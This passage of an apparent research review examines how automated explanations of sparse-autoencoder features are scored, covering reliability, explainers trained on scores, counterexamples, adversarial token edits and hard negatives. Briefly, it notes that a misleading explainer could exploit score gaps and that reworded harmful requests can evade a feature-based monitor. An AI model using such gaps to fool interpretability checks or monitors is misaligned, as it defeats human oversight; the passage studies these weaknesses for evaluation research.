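Cutting windows at random largely removes the position cue. In Chen's random windows, the best rule that always predicts activity at one fixed position scored 0.015. Joining several centred windows into a longer text does not remove the cue, because the peaks move to other predictable positions. A rule that predicted activity at those positions scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev did with the explanations (0.476).

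For fuzzing, the bound derived above suggests giving each silent window the marks of a randomly chosen activating window, so that the marks carry no information about the answer. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or try test items that use it.

Another control shuffles the explanations, so that the scorer receives one written for a different feature. If the score barely changes, the scorer was not relying on the explanation. On the random windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that simulated activations in much the same way as GPT-4 had, scored 0.194 and 0.019. So both models use the explanation when the position cue is gone.

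Chen recommends reporting the within-text part of any simulation score and, beside every score, the result of the best explanation-free rule on the same items. Without that baseline, it is hard to know whether 0.838 on a fuzzing test is good. These controls check whether the scorer uses the explanation, but an explanation that is partly wrong can still pass them. The earlier label "2000 and 2001" is wrong about "2001" but would easily beat a shuffled label and a position rule.

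### How much scores change with the pipeline

Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the explanation or the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation came from the text collection, the random draw of activating texts, the explainer, the wording of the explanation and the SAE architecture. Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE architectures, so architecture should have a visible effect. In Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models studied, the random draw accounted for 50% of the variation in simulation scores, the text collection for 38% and architecture for 2%. Architecture's largest share on any test was 15%, for detection in Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 46%.

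These shares are approximate, and the paper elsewhere puts the draw's share at 59% instead of 50%. The study also covers only three architectures, and a larger architectural change might matter more. Still, a small difference in score between two SAEs in different papers could easily come from the texts.

The reliability figures given earlier for simulation, detection and fuzzing are intraclass correlations, which van der Ben and colleagues calculate for each test and each kind of change:

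ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance due to stable differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance in the same feature's score when the test is repeated under different conditions. Suppose two features score 0.8 and 0.3 in one draw. If they get the same scores in the next draw, the ICC is 1. If they swap scores, the average stays at 0.55 but the estimated ICC is −1. A true variance can't be negative, but the estimate of σ²_between can be, because it subtracts the differences expected from noise alone.

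The table gives the values for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second. Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest activations are the ones a language model judges to fit the explanation.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
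| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Values above 0.75 count as good, but every test stays below 0.5 when the texts change. A low value across text collections is not always a fault, since a feature that responds to computer code may rarely respond to Wikipedia articles. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general web text.

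For one feature of Pythia-160M, the explainer gave what appears to be the same explanation in three of five draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation score varied between 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the simulation results. First, the average score differed greatly between draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia-160M, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus-8B, which has a 1 in 120 chance of happening if draws are independent. Something in the procedure probably shifted all the scores in a draw together, and the version of the ICC used for draws counts such shifts as unreliability. Shared shifts can't explain all of the unreliability, though, because they would not reshuffle the ten highest-scoring features, as a new draw did. Second, the simulation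 prompt calls for one number per text, although the paper describes the test as token-by-token. Predictions for every token might well be more stable.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, here whether the explanation is correct. Van der Ben and colleagues study only reliability. They propose that researchers repeat a test with several random draws before comparing SAEs, and distrust the scores if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They say that passing this check is a minimum condition and does not guarantee validity.

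A highly reliable score can still be wrong. The label "2000 and 2001" would get a high simulation score in almost every draw. The centre rule would be perfectly reliable when the wording changes, since it never uses the explanation. The high values in the last row of the table are therefore not enough to show that simulation and detection depend on what an explanation means. The shuffled control provides better evidence that they do.

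Poor reliability limits what we can conclude from a single score. An average over many draws may still be informative, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular explanation usually has only one score for it.

### Explainers selected or trained on a score

If scores are noisy, choosing the explanation with the highest score partly selects for luck. The five draws for the algebra feature averaged 0.26, so a researcher who reported only the best would give 0.73 for an explanation that hardly differed from the others. Scoring the chosen explanation again on fresh texts would remove this bias.

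The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish between the candidate explanations. Chen scored 105 explanations of 49 features, with about ten random windows for each feature. The best explanation on Neuronpedia's windows differed from the best on the random windows for 29% of features. But when each set was split in half, the two halves disagreed for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other, so ten windows were too few to show whether the cue had affected the choice.

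Training an explainer on a score goes further than selecting explanations by score, because the explainer can learn to write whatever raises the score. The explainer in *SAEExplainer* first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes six candidate explanations for each feature, and another model writes four texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those four texts. Training then makes the explainer more likely to write the highest-scoring candidate and less likely to write a lower-scoring one.

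This reward can favour explanations that are too broad, since only the best of the four texts counts. Suppose a feature is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If each text mentions one of the two years at random, the chance that at least one contains "2000" is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. The reward also doesn't penalise explanations that are too narrow. If the feature were equally active on both years, the label "2000" would still earn the full reward.

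The researchers tested the trained explainer on features it had not seen. This guards against memorisation but not against a flaw in the reward, which a test is more likely to reveal the more it differs from the reward. The test closest to the reward is generative accuracy. A model writes ten texts from the explanation, and the score is the share that bring the feature above half its recorded maximum. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer scored 58.4%, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations. The input score compares activations on texts written to fit the explanation with activations on texts written to be unrelated to it. The trained explainer scored 68.0% against 49.0%, but a label that gets only the subject right could often pass this test.

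The output score tests whether a judge can recognise the text that the model generates when the feature is amplified, which the reward does not test. The trained explainer scored 76.0%, GPT-5's explanations 70.0%, and Neuronpedia's default explanations 69.3%. The difference between the trained explainer and GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

The best evidence of real improvement is a test with human annotators. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 features and, for each feature, picked which of two similar texts strongly activated it. The other text did not activate it at all. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with the trained explainer's explanations and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones, while guessing would give 25. Training never used such pairs, so the gain probably doesn't come only from fitting the reward. The annotators averaged 40.7 with explanations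 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the trained explainer's lead over that model could be chance.

*SAEExplainer* also contains a sign of over-optimisation. When the researchers increased the number of candidates from two to six and then to ten, generative accuracy rose at each step but the output score fell. They suggest that stronger selection for activation produces narrower explanations that lose some of the feature's general meaning. The effect was modest, and they kept six candidates as a compromise. A deliberately misleading explainer could exploit the same gaps between an explanation's score and its accuracy, so a high score offers little assurance if the explainer may be untrustworthy.

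Training on existing explanations avoids this pressure but makes the explainer depend on the quality of those explanations. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain a feature from its direction in activation space, without seeing texts that activate it. They trained it on Neuronpedia explanations that a language-model judge rated as specific and well supported by the top examples. On three sets of unseen features, the best version agreed with Neuronpedia's explanations 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of the time.

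Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these references doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. The references come from top-activating examples, so a model that has learned to reproduce their mistakes would score higher for it, and a model that corrects them could score lower. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new model's explanation was "forever", which was always the most active token in the top examples.

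## Counterexample inputs written to break an explanation

The label "2000 and 2001" usually passes the tests described so far because ordinary text seldom contains "2001". A tester who suspects the label is wrong can write a sentence containing "2001", run it through the model and check whether the neuron is active. This finds rare mistakes far more efficiently than random sampling.

### Two directions of attack

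A tester can check whether a label is too broad by writing texts that fit the label and looking for ones that don't activate the feature. For example, suppose a feature is labeled "2000 and 2001" but activates on only one of those years. A language model asked to list phrases that fit the label will mention both years about equally often, so about half of its phrases will count against the label.

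To find out whether a label is too narrow, the tester looks for texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label. This is harder, because nearly all text falls outside a typical label and the tester can't tell from the label where to look. One approach is to search a large body of text for tokens that activate the feature and check whether the label covers them. Another is to guess what else the feature might respond to and write texts that contain it.

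### An audit of 300 neurons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether text that fits an explanation activates the neuron, and whether text that activates the neuron fits the explanation. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. For the second, the researchers searched a corpus for token sequences that activated each neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each sequence fitted the explanation.

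A manual check found over 95% of the sentences valid, and the researchers removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling because it receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, so the researchers used a short program for those explanations.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so on average half of the activating sequences fell outside the explanation. The F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), averaged 0.56. Explanations taken from randomly chosen other neurons scored 0.00, so the original explanations contained information about their neurons.

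F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. All 300 explanations had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect. Each F1 score is also noisy. With 20 sentences and a true precision of 0.64, the standard error of the measured precision is about 0.11. The result suggests that, among explanations with high simulation scores, the score doesn't predict which ones are accurate. It doesn't show whether explanations that score 0.9 are better than those that score 0.1.

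Some of the errors had a pattern. The neuron labelled "days of the week" actually responded to words that follow "on". It was active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and often inactive on weekdays that didn't. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about equally active when the researchers replaced "negligible" with "drastic" or "minor" with "major". They found at least six such antonym cases among 100 explanations they inspected by hand. In most of the others, the neuron was active on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as one would expect if single neurons respond to several things.

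Huang and colleagues also tested whether a label fitted a group of neurons better than a single one. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar labels, and F1 rose to 0.73. But a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from training the classifier rather than from the labels.

These figures are for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in an old model, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current explanations of SAE features are. Huang and colleagues also ran intervention tests on the same collection, and the results were even worse.

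### Features labelled "reasoning"

Most of the labels so far name words or subjects, and it is easy to tell whether a text fits them. Researchers have also claimed to find SAE features for reasoning, and Ma and colleagues set out to refute such claims.

Researchers usually find such features by comparing their activations on two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 pieces of reasoning text and 1,000 pieces of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation on each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100 as candidates. They repeated this for different models, layers and datasets. In the main experiments, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features separated the two kinds of text.

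But reasoning text also differs from web text in style. It is full of phrases such as "wait", "let us consider" and "I need to". Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up the phrases and lose the reasoning. They write an activation as

h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is a fixed direction for the recurring phrase, and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, standing for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The SAE's sparsity penalty, with weight λ, reduces the size of every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The phrase keeps a − λ/2. The expected squared length of what survives from the varying part is at most

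b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

Suppose a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and k − 1 = 100. The phrase coordinate falls from 1 to 0.75. The other 100 coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, so few of them exceed the cut-off of 0.25, and at most 1.4% of their combined squared length remains.

The argument shows how a phrase detector could form even when the activation contains much more than the phrase. It doesn't rule out reasoning features, because it assumes the phrase is the only stable part of the activation. If reasoning had a fixed direction of its own, the penalty would preserve that too. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

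They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not respond to non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. Its activation must stay stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning. They select features that meet the first criterion by comparing activations on reasoning and other text, then test the other two criteria in two further experiments.

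### Inserting a few tokens

If a feature detects reasoning, adding a few words typical of reasoning to a recipe or a news story shouldn't activate it. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning text and inserted three of them into pieces of web text. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting frequent two- and three-token sequences instead. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the largest of the eight effects.

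The table gives the cut-offs and results for three configurations, which are combinations of model, layer and dataset. All three use s1K, a set of difficult maths problems with worked reasoning. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the insertion had no effect.

| Class | Cut-off | Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
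| Token-driven | d ≥ 0.8, p < 0.01 | 23% | 66% | 2% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5, p < 0.05 | 16% | 14% | 36% |
| Context-dependent | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 55% | 11% | 44% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserting a few tokens activated 45% to 90% of candidates across 22 configurations. That range fits their 14 main configurations, but in the additional ones, which cover other models and other ways of ranking features, the share ranges from 43% to 96%.

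"Became active" overstates the effect in the weakest class. If activations followed a normal distribution, d = 0.2 would mean that a random altered text had a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect and 71% for d = 0.8. The share with large effects is between 23% and 66% in the main configurations, and 1% or 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that ignores the inserted tokens would very rarely reach 0.2 by chance, even when the largest of eight effects is used. Taking the largest effect matters more for features near a cut-off. If the true effect were 0.15, a single method would reach 0.2 about one time in five, and the largest of eight would do so more often. The rule also means that a feature's effect has to stay below the cut-off for all eight methods, which is reasonable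 for a claim that typical phrases alone never activate it.

A more serious weakness is that the baseline is the unaltered text rather than the same text with three unrelated tokens added. Putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of features in one configuration, and some of that effect may come from adding any tokens at all.

In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, inserting tokens raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The inserted tokens seem to reproduce some very strong activations, but the typical text still activates these features less than reasoning text does.

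### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features in the context-dependent class were given a second test. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens, several reasoning passages that strongly activated it, and the activation on each token. It first proposed a pattern that the feature might actually detect. It then wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the activating passages, keeping their reasoning but changing the vocabulary, syntax or style.

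Each round produced five texts of each kind. The process stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. The activation cut-offs for success, given in the first section, were half the feature's maximum for non-reasoning texts and a twentieth of it for paraphrases.

Gemini then classified the feature using all the results. In the main experiments it examined 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. The 126 analyses in the additional configurations had the same outcome.

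Many of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature was active on reasoning passages that began with phrases like "First, I need to identify", but it was also strongly active on "First, I need to" in passages about coring an apple or finding a suitcase at an airport. Another responded to words for handling things one at a time, such as "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for ironing shirts and packing china. A third was active on a passage working out how many stickers Jane has left, but not after Gemini rewrote the subtraction without phrases such as "I need to".

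These results count against the label "reasoning", but they don't establish the labels Gemini proposed instead. Several of these replacements describe first-person planning phrases in such similar terms that they could easily be swapped between features.

### Was the test too hard?

A refuter with enough attempts can break almost any label. Suppose that a feature responds correctly to 90% of the texts written against it. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least three successes in 50 attempts is

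1 − 0.9⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ − 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.89.

So Gemini would very probably find its three non-reasoning texts, and the same calculation applies to the paraphrases. A rule that counts counterexamples without dividing by the number of attempts can't distinguish a feature that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is wrong 90% of the time.

However, Gemini rarely needed many attempts, so for most features the refutation doesn't depend on the generous limit. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 cases. Of these, 75% finished within two rounds, which means at least three successes in ten attempts or fewer, and only three went to the tenth round.

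A more serious concern is that some counterexamples may be inaccurate. Texts were accepted based only on their activation, and Gemini was responsible for keeping reasoning out of the text or, in a paraphrase, preserving it. Some of the published examples are doubtful. One supposedly non-reasoning text begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and goes on to check the recommended pressure and look for a low tyre. Many readers would call that simple reasoning. In a paraphrase that was meant to preserve reasoning, Gemini seems to have turned a passage about working out how to answer a question on AI research into plain statements about generative AI, so a reasoning detector arguably should not activate on it.

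The definition is also strict. A feature that responded to both a phrase and the reasoning around it would fail the second criterion, even though it might help the model reason. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and add that reasoning might depend on many features together, none of which represents it alone. Their conclusion applies only to single features selected by contrast.

Another of their results supports that narrower conclusion without relying on Gemini's judgement. They also selected candidates using a second reasoning dataset, with questions from many fields. In each of the six Gemma 3 model and layer combinations they compared, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same as for s1K. The overlap should be larger if the features detect reasoning in general rather than the phrasing of one dataset.

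*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) provides evidence that this type of test can be passed. It compares ordinary SAEs, which work on single tokens, with SAEs that work on chunks of text. The researchers looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. They then altered passages in two ways, either removing the verbal cues but keeping the reasoning, or removing the reasoning but keeping the cues. For backtracking, the best chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the passages without cues, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

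The measure counts how often the feature is active on passages that its label covers, so it corresponds to precision here, although the paper calls it "cue-free recall". The other set is necessary because a feature that was active on everything would detect all the passages without cues. Reporting rates also shows degrees of success. A feature that missed a third of the passages would probably fail under Ma and colleagues' rule, since it would be easy to find three paraphrases that don't activate it, but it would be much better than one that missed 95%.

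### Bad explanation or bad feature?

To tell a wrong label from a patchy feature, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use several scores together.

- **Clarity** measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than random natural texts do. It is |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a random written text has a higher activation than a random natural one. Ties have to count as half, since an SAE feature is silent on most texts.
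- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts only. The researchers draw texts from the feature's highest activations and from lower levels, and a language model rates whether the labelled concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. The partly present cases are left out.
- **Purity** uses the same rated texts to measure whether the strongest activations all fall on the labelled concept. It is low if the feature is also strongly active on other things, which means that the label is too narrow.

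A fourth score, faithfulness, uses interventions.

One SAE feature was active on the idiom "under someone's belt", meaning experience gained, but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low. The natural texts that mentioned belts probably came mostly from the feature's top activations and so contained the idiom, whereas a model writing about belts would describe clothing. The feature was consistent, but the label was too broad. Another feature's label captured the main concept, but purity was low because the feature also responded to unrelated things.

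The second diagnosis is less certain than the first. Low purity shows that the label leaves something out, but a longer label might cover it. Puri and colleagues accept a feature with several unrelated meanings as long as its description includes them all, so low purity alone doesn't mean a feature can't be explained.

The scores also support the finding that simulation misses some errors. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions that a specially trained explainer had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average description, and worse purity.

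The labels fitted less well in larger dictionaries. For SAEs fitted to Gemma 2 2B, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels was 0.43 with about 16,000 features and 0.29 with about 65,000. Purity fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

But the features themselves may also be less dependable in larger SAEs. Tian and colleagues ran their label-free test, in which a language model imitates activating texts, on SAEs of different sizes. The average share of new texts that activated the feature was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. They found the same decline in seven types of SAE. The comparison is imperfect because they discarded 51% of features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, mostly for being too rare or for no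 longer responding when the passages were shortened.

Few features scored low on this test, but some scored very low. Of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores mentioned in the first section, 23 were active on a fifth or less of the new texts.

Using the two approaches together can show whether a fault lies in the label or in the feature. If texts written from real examples nearly always activate the feature but texts written from its label often don't, the label is probably wrong. If both often fail, the feature activates inconsistently. Tian and colleagues saw signs of faulty labels in early trials, where adding automatic descriptions to the examples made the new texts *less* likely to activate the feature, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

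### How the inputs can mislead

Removing ambiguous sentences from a test, as Huang and colleagues did, can favor vague labels. If the label is "pizza and related food items", a tester may drop every sentence about mozzarella. This protects precise labels from unfair tests, but it also removes the inputs most likely to refute vague ones. Deciding what the label covers before measuring any activations, and then counting the borderline cases, would penalize vagueness.

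The choice of examples matters as much. One explanation in Huang and colleagues' audit was "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking". About half of the 20 examples GPT-3.5 generated for it expressed importance, and "crucial" appeared twice. A neuron that responded only to words of importance would have a precision of about 0.5 on this list, but only about 0.33 if the examples were split equally among the three meanings.

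Typical examples can hide a mistake. The "n't" label would seem accurate if most of the generated sentences used "can't". Listing the kinds of input a label covers and testing each one would prevent this.

A generator can also put its own text in the wrong category. In Puri and colleagues' comparison of raters, GPT-4o mini's ratings matched those of the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, and 45% of those it rated as partly containing it. Leaving out the partial cases therefore makes the scores more dependable, but it also removes the texts near the edge of a concept, where a label that is slightly too broad would fail.

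Texts written as counterexamples may also be unnatural. Gemini packed its counterexamples with trigger words, producing sentences such as "I first comprehensively filtered the water supply". A feature's activity on such a sentence is evidence about the feature, but it may be poor evidence of how often the label is wrong in ordinary use. Puri and colleagues take their negative examples from natural text because they worry that a model told to avoid a concept will write in a distorted way.

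### When the input is adversarial

The extreme case is an input that an algorithm has optimised to change a feature's activation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) let such an algorithm replace or add a single token in a short text. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, this changed whether a feature was active for over 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. The algorithm also switched off features with clear, well-established labels on Neuronpedia.

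The underlying model seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect the general subject or tone of a text, such as whether it was about business. The classifiers' miss rate was at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts than on the originals. This suggests that the fragility lies largely in the SAE's features, but it isn't conclusive. A classifier for "business" doesn't check whether the text still contains the more specific concept that a feature represents, and replacing one word in ten can change what a text means.

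If the altered text still fits the label but the feature is inactive, then the feature is not active on all texts that fit the label. But this gives little reason to prefer another label, because much the same attack would deactivate the feature whatever its label was, so even a correct label would fail. "Won't" is better evidence against the "n't" label because a rival explanation, that the feature responds to the ending of "can't", correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on "won't".

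Li and colleagues' synonym experiment helps separate brittleness under attack from ordinary unreliability. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, none of the selected features switched on or off, but these features had the highest or lowest activations on the text and so were the least likely to change. Only 66% to 73% of the most active features remained in that set after the replacement. An explanation of a strongly active feature may therefore hold up under ordinary rewording and still fail under attack, while explanations of weakly active features may be unreliable even without an attacker.

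How much an adversarial failure matters depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to know what a feature usually responds to can treat the failure as a defect of the feature and keep the label. Someone who uses a feature labelled "harmful requests" to monitor a model can't, because people sending harmful requests can word them to avoid detection. The monitor's user needs to know what share of harmful requests the feature detects when people do this, and precision on ordinary sentences doesn't measure that.

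## Near-miss texts and rival features

Writing a counterexample requires a guess about how the explanation might be wrong. A tester without such a guess can search existing text for hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts but don't activate the feature, and check whether the explanation wrongly covers them. The difficulty of this test depends mostly on which non-activating texts the tester picks.

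### One label, three scores

Take EleutherAI's example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and give it the label "the word stop". Suppose a scorer applies the label perfectly. It accepts every activating text, but it also accepts a fraction q of the silent ones, namely those with "stop" in another setting, such as "bus stop". Its balanced accuracy is

½(1 + 1 − q) = 1 − q/2.

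Suppose one text in 400 contains "stop", and "don't" or "won't" comes before it in one of every 20 such texts. If the silent texts are chosen at random, q is about 0.0024 and the label "stop" scores 0.999. If half of the silent texts contain "stop" without either word before it, the label scores 0.75. If all of them do, it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The accurate label, "stop after don't or won't", would score 1 in all three cases.

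In ordinary text, the broad label would have a precision of 0.05, meaning that 19 out of 20 texts it predicts will activate the feature would not. This doesn't show up in the test with random texts because half of the test's items activate the feature, compared with one text in 8,000 in ordinary use.

A score on hard negatives can also make a label look worse than it is. If a label is wrong only about one rare word, and every test text that doesn't activate the feature contains that word, the label scores 0.5 even though it is nearly always right in practice. Hard negatives are useful for showing that an error exists, but the tester needs a natural sample of texts that fit the label to measure how common the error is.

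Near-miss texts also don't reveal when a label is too narrow. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", but its label is "'stop' after 'don't'". The label correctly predicts that the feature won't activate on "bus stop", so only an activating text with "won't" would count against it.

### Finding the near misses

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) selects sentences that don't activate the feature but are similar to ones that do. It reports that these sentences refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. McCann describes the sentences as matched by meaning, which should work well for features about a subject but could miss errors about particular words. For the "stop" feature, this matching might retrieve sentences about refusing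 to quit but none containing "bus stop".

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also divide the explanation into components and revise it repeatedly with a tree-based method, and they report that both changes improve quality. The components are meant for features that respond to several unrelated things, which a single phrase tends to describe vaguely. They should also make refutation more informative, because a counterexample can rule out one component without ruling out the others. A tree, unlike a single chain of revisions, can keep alternative revisions until there is more evidence. Extra components can also fit accidents of the sample, so a longer explanation needs to be tested on new negative examples.

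Texts that activate a similar feature are another source of near misses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used texts on which the tested feature was silent but a feature with a similar direction in activation space was active. They tested explanations of 100 randomly chosen SAE features for each of eight models. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations from activating texts only, and Mistral Small judged whether each test text would activate the feature. Delisle and Tan then swapped the two models' roles. The score is the probability that the judge rates a random activating text above a random silent one, so 0.5 is chance.

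| SAE fitted to | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

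With random negatives, the features of Gemma 2 9B seem clearly better explained than those of GPT-2, and Qwen seems a better explainer than Mistral. With hard negatives, both differences nearly disappear. The more capable models' features may have had an advantage only in the easy part of the test, recognising the general kind of text. Overly broad labels can't explain the whole drop in scores from random to hard negatives, because some of it would occur even with perfect explanations, as the judge has to make finer distinctions.

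The choice of negatives can also change which SAE scores higher. Delisle and Tan propose training SAEs after removing the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in activations. With Mistral's explanations of the 100 GPT-2 features whose removal did the most damage, their SAE scored 0.715 to the standard SAE's 0.665 with random negatives, but 0.619 to 0.629 with hard ones. With Qwen's explanations, their SAE scored more than 0.2 higher than the standard one with either kind of negative.

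Because near misses expose vague labels, they could also be shown to the explainer before it writes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) does this for vision models, and showing contrasting images made the candidate labels more descriptive and discriminating. It also chooses among the candidates with a score that discounts whatever the contrasting images contain. The test then needs new near misses, since the explainer may have worded its label to exclude only the ones it was shown.

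### Labels that fit many features

Hard negatives taken from a similar feature test whether a label tells the two features apart. Most features in McCann's collection shared their label with another feature, so the label alone could not do that. If N is the number of features and nₐ the number with label a, the information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to is

I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ.

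Picking out one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits. After reading the label, 2.85 bits of uncertainty remain on average, and the difference is the 6.65 bits given earlier. The label "plural nouns", shared by 101 features, contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 bits, about a third of the remaining uncertainty. The 129 features that have a label of their own contribute nothing.

Part of this overlap arises because the annotators kept labels short, at three words on average, and put some distinctions in separate notes, which the count ignores. For example, notes on different "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and multiple languages. Most features had no notes, however. The count also probably understates the overlap because it requires labels to match exactly, which makes "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) different labels.

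The count also leaves out each feature's location, which any catalogue lists next to its label. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in two models. If they were spread evenly, someone who knew the location would choose among five or six features instead of 101. A model passes information from layer to layer, so we could expect separate SAEs fitted to different layers to each find a plural-noun feature. McCann insists that such features are distinct parts of the mechanism, but also accepts that some repetition may be benign and reveal something about the model. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 occur in more than one layer.

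Repeated labels are harder to justify when the features are at the same location. Ten features at a single location have the label "she", and nine at a single location have the label "he". Two features that are always active together add little to an SAE, so these probably differ in some way that the labels leave out.

McCann also proves that ordinary scores can't detect shared labels. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts, any score that compares the label with the activations must be the same for both. The proof doesn't cover features that differ on the test texts. If two features differ on any text, a shared label can't be exactly right about both. For example, if a feature labelled "plural nouns" is active only in algebra, its label is too broad, and a text that mentions cats outside algebra would show this without reference to any other feature.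 If labels are read strictly, then, most shared labels are ordinary errors of precision or recall that went unnoticed because the test texts were too easy. The exceptions are features that respond to the same inputs and differ only in their location or in their effect on the output.

### Testing a feature against its rivals

McCann's proposed remedy, the discrimination score, puts a feature f up against the k features most similar to it. Similarity here is the number of texts on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. For each rival g, the tester draws one text t⁺ on which f is active and g silent, and one text t⁻ on which g is active and f silent. A judge J reads only f's explanation E and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is

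S(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P[ J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E) ].

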